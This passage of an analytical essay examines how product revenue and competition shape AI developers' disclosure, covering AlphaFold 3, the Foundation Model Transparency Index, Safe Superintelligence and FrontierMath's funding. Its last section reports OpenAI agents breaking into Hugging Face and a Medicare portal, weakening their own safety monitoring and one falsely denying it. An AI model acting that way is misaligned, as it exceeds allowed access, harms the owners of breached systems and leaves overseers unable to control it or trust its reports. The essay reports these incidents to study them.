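Competition therefore looks like the best explanation for the change in February, with expected revenue as one reason it mattered so much. Comparing developers that face the same rivals but depend on product sales to different degrees could provide better evidence. If those with other income weaken their rules just as quickly, the need for revenue is probably not the main cause. Researchers would have to account for how capable each developer's models are, since a company far behind the frontier gives up little by promising caution.

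A law like Amodei's would allow a more direct test. If it bound all the leading developers and Anthropic then restored its general promise to pause, that would support the company's claim that competition had been the obstacle. If Anthropic still resisted the promise, or lobbied for shorter waits when sales slowed, revenue would look more important.

The pause in releases offers an earlier test. Anthropic could announce a limit on how many harmful requests its new classifiers may miss if releases are to resume, and let an outside body measure the misses. If it resumed releases only after meeting that limit, the decision would look like a response to evidence. If it resumed sooner, outsiders could check whether a rival had just launched a better model or Anthropic's sales had begun to fall.

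## How product revenue affects what AI developers publish

Outsiders can judge Anthropic's pause in releases only if the company publishes figures that it has commercial reasons to keep private. Competitors can copy published methods, and lawyers can quote published risk reports in court. But sales also give a developer reasons to publish. A business that builds on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risk, so it may want to see test results before it buys. Investors need to know what could go wrong, so Anthropic estimated in its prospectus how much revenue came from customers who broke its rules. Some laws also require documentation.

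How these pressures balance probably depends on the type of information:

- Methods include the data, computing power and techniques behind a model. Competitors can use these details, so a developer that sells its models has good reason to hide them.
- Reports of risks and incidents can frighten customers or help people sue, but careful customers and regulators ask for them.
- Funding ties show who paid for a test and what they got in return. Customers have little reason to ask about these, so a developer may lose nothing by staying quiet.

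### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind makes AlphaFold, a series of AI models that predict the shapes of proteins. It released the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021. In May 2024, Nature published DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and other molecules, but DeepMind withheld the code. Scientists could use the model only through a website, which limited the types of predictions they could make, according to Data Phoenix. They could make at most ten predictions a day, according to GGR Newsletter.

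Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper for Nature, repeatedly asked for the code and never received it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). He and other scientists sent Nature a letter protesting that nobody could test or reproduce the paper's claims. More than 1,000 people eventually signed it, GEN reports. Nature's own policy is for authors to make their code promptly available to readers.

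DeepMind said that the AlphaFold 3 website balanced researchers' access against the company's commercial interests, according to a Nature news story reprinted by Human Progress. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that grew out of DeepMind, was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs. Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest a different reason for limiting access, that open code might endanger biosecurity. A critical opinion article in Undark points out that DeepMind never explicitly gave this reason.

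Within days of the protest, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024 (*AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source*). Anyone can download the code for non-commercial use. Only academics can request the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), and DeepMind decides whether to approve each request.

These terms fit a commercial motive better than a safety motive. A ban on commercial use keeps out rival drug companies, but someone trying to make a weapon would ignore it. Approving each request for the weights could serve either purpose. DeepMind's commercial interests therefore probably made this restriction tighter, as commercial interests may also have done with Fable's hidden limit on AI research. The restriction may have improved safety, because fewer people could misuse the model, but it also made DeepMind's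 claims harder to check. Commercial interests can therefore lead a developer both to accept less risk and to disclose less.

Isomorphic has since published even less about its own work. On 10 February 2026 it released a 27-page technical report on IsoDDE, a more powerful system for designing drugs. Scientific American reports that the results impressed scientists in the field, but that Isomorphic has not shared the system and says little about how to achieve similar results. The protesters in 2024 could appeal to a journal's rules on sharing code, but no journal's rules applied to the IsoDDE report because Isomorphic published it itself.

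### Measuring disclosure

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index to try to measure whether AI developers in general are becoming more secretive, which a single case cannot show. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions: 34 about how the company built its main model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

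The researchers approached 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on six other companies they considered important, including Anthropic. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by almost ten points. The score therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into responding.

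The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Much of the recent fall comes from changes to the Index. The researchers replaced 55 of the questions, left only nine unchanged, and added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only five or six points, and tougher questions may explain some of that. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, improved a great deal, while the other seven declined.

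Cases where a company stopped answering a question it had answered before are better evidence. In 2024 OpenAI said that Microsoft's Azure service supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it named no supplier. It also published much less about how it enforced its usage rules. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing how much data it had trained its model on. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

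Disclosure about methods follows a different pattern from disclosure about risks. The table shows the share of available points that five of the companies earned on four topics.

| Topic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | IBM | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% | 100% | 31% |
| Computing power | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 100% | 26% |
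| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 32% |
| Protections built into the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 80% | 37% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed less about their methods than Google and Meta did, but much more about risks. One might expect this from companies that started with a safety mission and now have valuable methods to protect. The risk scores are rough because they are based on only five questions, each worth 20 points.

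In its entry, Anthropic said it withheld 27 answers to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google gave both commercial and safety reasons, saying that exact computing figures could reveal its approach to competitors and help people with bad intentions. Yet both companies described how they protect their models from theft, even though secrecy there would be easier to defend on safety grounds. Competition therefore probably explains more of their silence about methods than safety does.

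Companies also publish results about their models' capabilities more readily than results about their risks. Twelve of the 13 reported capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only three reported how well their models' protections worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help sell a model, while risk results might help customers sue.

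### Whether selling to businesses makes a developer more open

Wan and colleagues found that developers that sell mainly to businesses were far more open than the rest. The four companies in this group had an average final score of 68, compared with 30 for the seven that served both businesses and consumers and 23 for the two that served mainly consumers. The researchers think demand from businesses may explain the difference, because businesses have more reason than consumers to ask about a model's training data and tests.

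That may be part of the explanation, but the comparison is weak. All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, and companies that did so scored about twice as high as those that left the work to the researchers. Among the companies serving both kinds of customers, only Google and OpenAI wrote their own, and they averaged 38. Amazon, the largest of the business-focused companies, scored almost the same, at 39. The business-focused group's high average comes from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Their models are less advanced than those of the leading developers, so they may have fewer secrets to protect.

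The Index also allows a rough comparison of companies by how much they depend on selling their models. Wan and colleagues contrast established technology companies, which have other sources of income, with start-ups that depend almost entirely on their models. The result depends on whether xAI, a young AI developer that also owns the social network X, counts as established. If it does, the established companies average 41 and the start-ups 40. If it counts as a start-up, the averages are 46 and 37. The first comparison shows no sign that dependence on model sales reduces disclosure. The gap in the second could be such a sign, but IBM's score of 95 accounts for most of it, and 13 companies are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

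Wan and colleagues conclude that companies' own choices matter more than industry-wide pressures. The wide range of scores supports this, since IBM earned every point on methods while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. But the researchers left out non-profits and universities, so the Index cannot show whether a developer that sells nothing would be more open. The Index also scores whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is complete or true, and it gives a list of software changes as much credit as a risk threshold.

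European law may raise future scores. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026, and Wan and colleagues expect companies to disclose more as a result. The summaries would help people whose work the developers copied, but would reveal little about how often safeguards fail.

### What company researchers write about

Developers also choose which research to publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined generative AI papers published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Most of the papers came from a public database, and others were added from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. Credit for joint papers was divided among institutions according to each one's share of the authors.

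The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in everyday use, such as misinformation, medical use, persuasion and copyright. These words appeared in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The researchers argue that companies neglect these subjects because the findings could hurt sales or encourage lawsuits and regulation.

The gap is smaller than the argument implies. If the companies had covered these subjects as often as the universities did, they would have published about 25 more papers in just over five years. The companies also covered hallucinations, coding mistakes and other errors of fact more often than the universities did, in 1.6% of their papers compared with 0.8%. They covered misinformation less often, in 0.5% of their papers compared with 1.5%. This fits a commercial explanation, because customers notice a chatbot's mistakes,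 whereas misinformation often harms people who never bought the product. But each company figure represents fewer than 25 papers.

Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, about 17% compared with 12% for universities. Much of this work was on testing models and training them to behave as intended before release. Strauss and colleagues partly attribute this emphasis to a long-standing concern with extreme risks from AI. A laboratory founded because of such risks would probably study them even if it had nothing to sell.

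Their method has several weaknesses. A keyword search misses papers that use different words, and the researchers relied on an AI model to decide which papers were about safety. They also left out system cards, where developers report many of their risk tests, so the study probably understates how much companies disclose. The researchers could not see work that a company had done but not published.

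They also report that Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023, and cite press reports that it may have held research back for competitive reasons. The timing is consistent with that explanation, since the lab had become responsible for Gemini, Google's main AI product. But Microsoft and three of the universities also published noticeably less, which suggests that something else contributed to the fall, possibly a delay in adding papers to the database.

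The study recommends giving outsiders access to records of how people use AI systems. Approved academics would see limited samples, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. In return, companies would get some legal protection, which would address their fear of lawsuits more directly than a general appeal for openness.

### Safe Superintelligence

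If product sales were the main cause of secrecy, a developer with nothing to sell should be fairly open. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company planned to develop a safe superintelligence without releasing other products first, so that short-term commercial pressure would not distract it.

Investors have funded this plan. Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion before July 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia bought a large stake in it. Dina (2026) calls the company "a lab with no product" in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Nvidia did not disclose what it paid, but people familiar with the deal told Reuters it was $5 billion, according to TechNews' *傳輝達砸 50 億美元，投資 OpenAI 共同創辦人新創公司* (2026). Safe Superintelligence expected the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

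The company has nevertheless published almost none of its research. 卜 reports in *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃* that Nvidia decided to invest after a rare look at the work. So investors may demand information without making a company more open to the public, because a private investor can inspect the research in confidence. But anyone can read the prospectus for a public share sale like Anthropic's.

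In July 2026, Safe Superintelligence had no revenue and no plans to sell anything soon, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might be about to present its first product. The newspaper's Hebrew edition describes technology meant to overcome existing models' limited memory and adapt to each user in real time (גלעד (2026), in *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*). If the company sells this technology, its original plan to operate without products will have lasted little more than two years.

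This case shows that a developer can be very secretive without product revenue, but not that revenue has no effect on secrecy. Investors who put in billions of dollars expect to profit eventually, and the company's unpublished ideas may be its most valuable asset. The company also has less to report than OpenAI or Anthropic because it has no customers, and so no customer misuse to disclose. A non-profit that built equally advanced models and never intended to sell them would make a better comparison, but it would struggle to pay for the computing.

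### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The following month, OpenAI presented its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on the benchmark. According to Fortune (2025), earlier models from OpenAI and Google had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until around the time of the o3 presentation.

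According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 presentation. Even then, Epoch AI did not say who owned the problems or could see the solutions.

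Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. One of Epoch AI's contractors complained about this in a post on LessWrong, and Tamay Besiroglu, the organisation's associate director, apologised and wrote that Epoch AI should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians. The contract only partly explains why Epoch AI did not tell them, since it later said that it had always been free to disclose that an AI company was the sponsor.

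OpenAI's access mattered because a model that has trained on the solutions can score well without being good at mathematics. OpenAI had promised not to train on them, but only verbally, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the discussion that followed the complaint. The Decoder reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems held back from OpenAI.

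Besiroglu had written about that held-back set as if it already existed, while Glazer said that Epoch AI was still developing it. The economist Paul Romer criticised these statements as muddled in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. The plan also became weaker, because Glazer had described problems that OpenAI would never have seen, but under the final arrangement OpenAI receives the text of 50 problems without the solutions. A company could hire mathematicians to solve them, although that would be slow and expensive.

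A set of 50 problems can expose serious cheating but not a slightly inflated score. A model that can really solve 25% of such problems would usually score between 14% and 38% on a set that small. Something would clearly have been wrong if OpenAI's model had scored 2%, but a score of 18% would have proved little.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish that information. These changes make the funding visible, but they leave the sponsor with considerable control. OpenAI still owns the original problems, and Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. OpenAI also commissioned a harder set of problems.

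There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated, but the episode shows that a company can pay for a test, see most of the answers and decide when the public learns about the arrangement, rather like the companies whose contracts restrict what academics may publish. Knowing who paid would be at least as important for a safety test. A sponsor wants its model to score high on a mathematics benchmark, but a sponsor that wants to sell a model has reason to hope for a low score on a test of whether the model could help to make a weapon. Only five of the 13 developers in the Transparency Index named the outsiders they hire to evaluate risks.

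### OpenAI's reports on its own agents

OpenAI has published many examples of its AI agents misbehaving, even though it is trying to sell agents. In July 2026 it said that its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, during an internal test. The models had found a weakness in the closed test environment, according to 余 (2026) in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its agents, most from May or June, Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

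These reports can hurt a developer's business. 余 writes that Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, IBM and others formed an alliance to build open-source security tools for AI in response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join. The incident therefore gave other companies a chance to present open-source tools as the safer choice.

OpenAI's account of the break-in is limited evidence of openness, because Hugging Face might have revealed it anyway. Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are stronger evidence, because they happened inside the company and outsiders might never have learned of them. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying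 explanation, which is unlikely to reassure customers. Anthropic's regular risk reports also include some uncomfortable judgements about its own models.

OpenAI has been slower to inform some of the people affected. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). OpenAI might have delayed for commercial reasons, or it might have needed time to discover or understand what its agent had done.

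Publishing agents' failures may also be good for OpenAI's business. Customers who give agents access to their own computers need to know how the agents can fail, and they would probably react worse to a problem that the company hid and a journalist revealed than to one the company disclosed itself. This motive is strongest for failures that customers might see for themselves. It gives OpenAI less reason to report a stranger's successful misuse of a model.

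Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many cases it has left out. An outside body with a complete log of OpenAI's incidents could count them, just as researchers used FDA files to count unpublished antidepressant trials. It could also check whether OpenAI takes longer to publish cases when a product launch is near.
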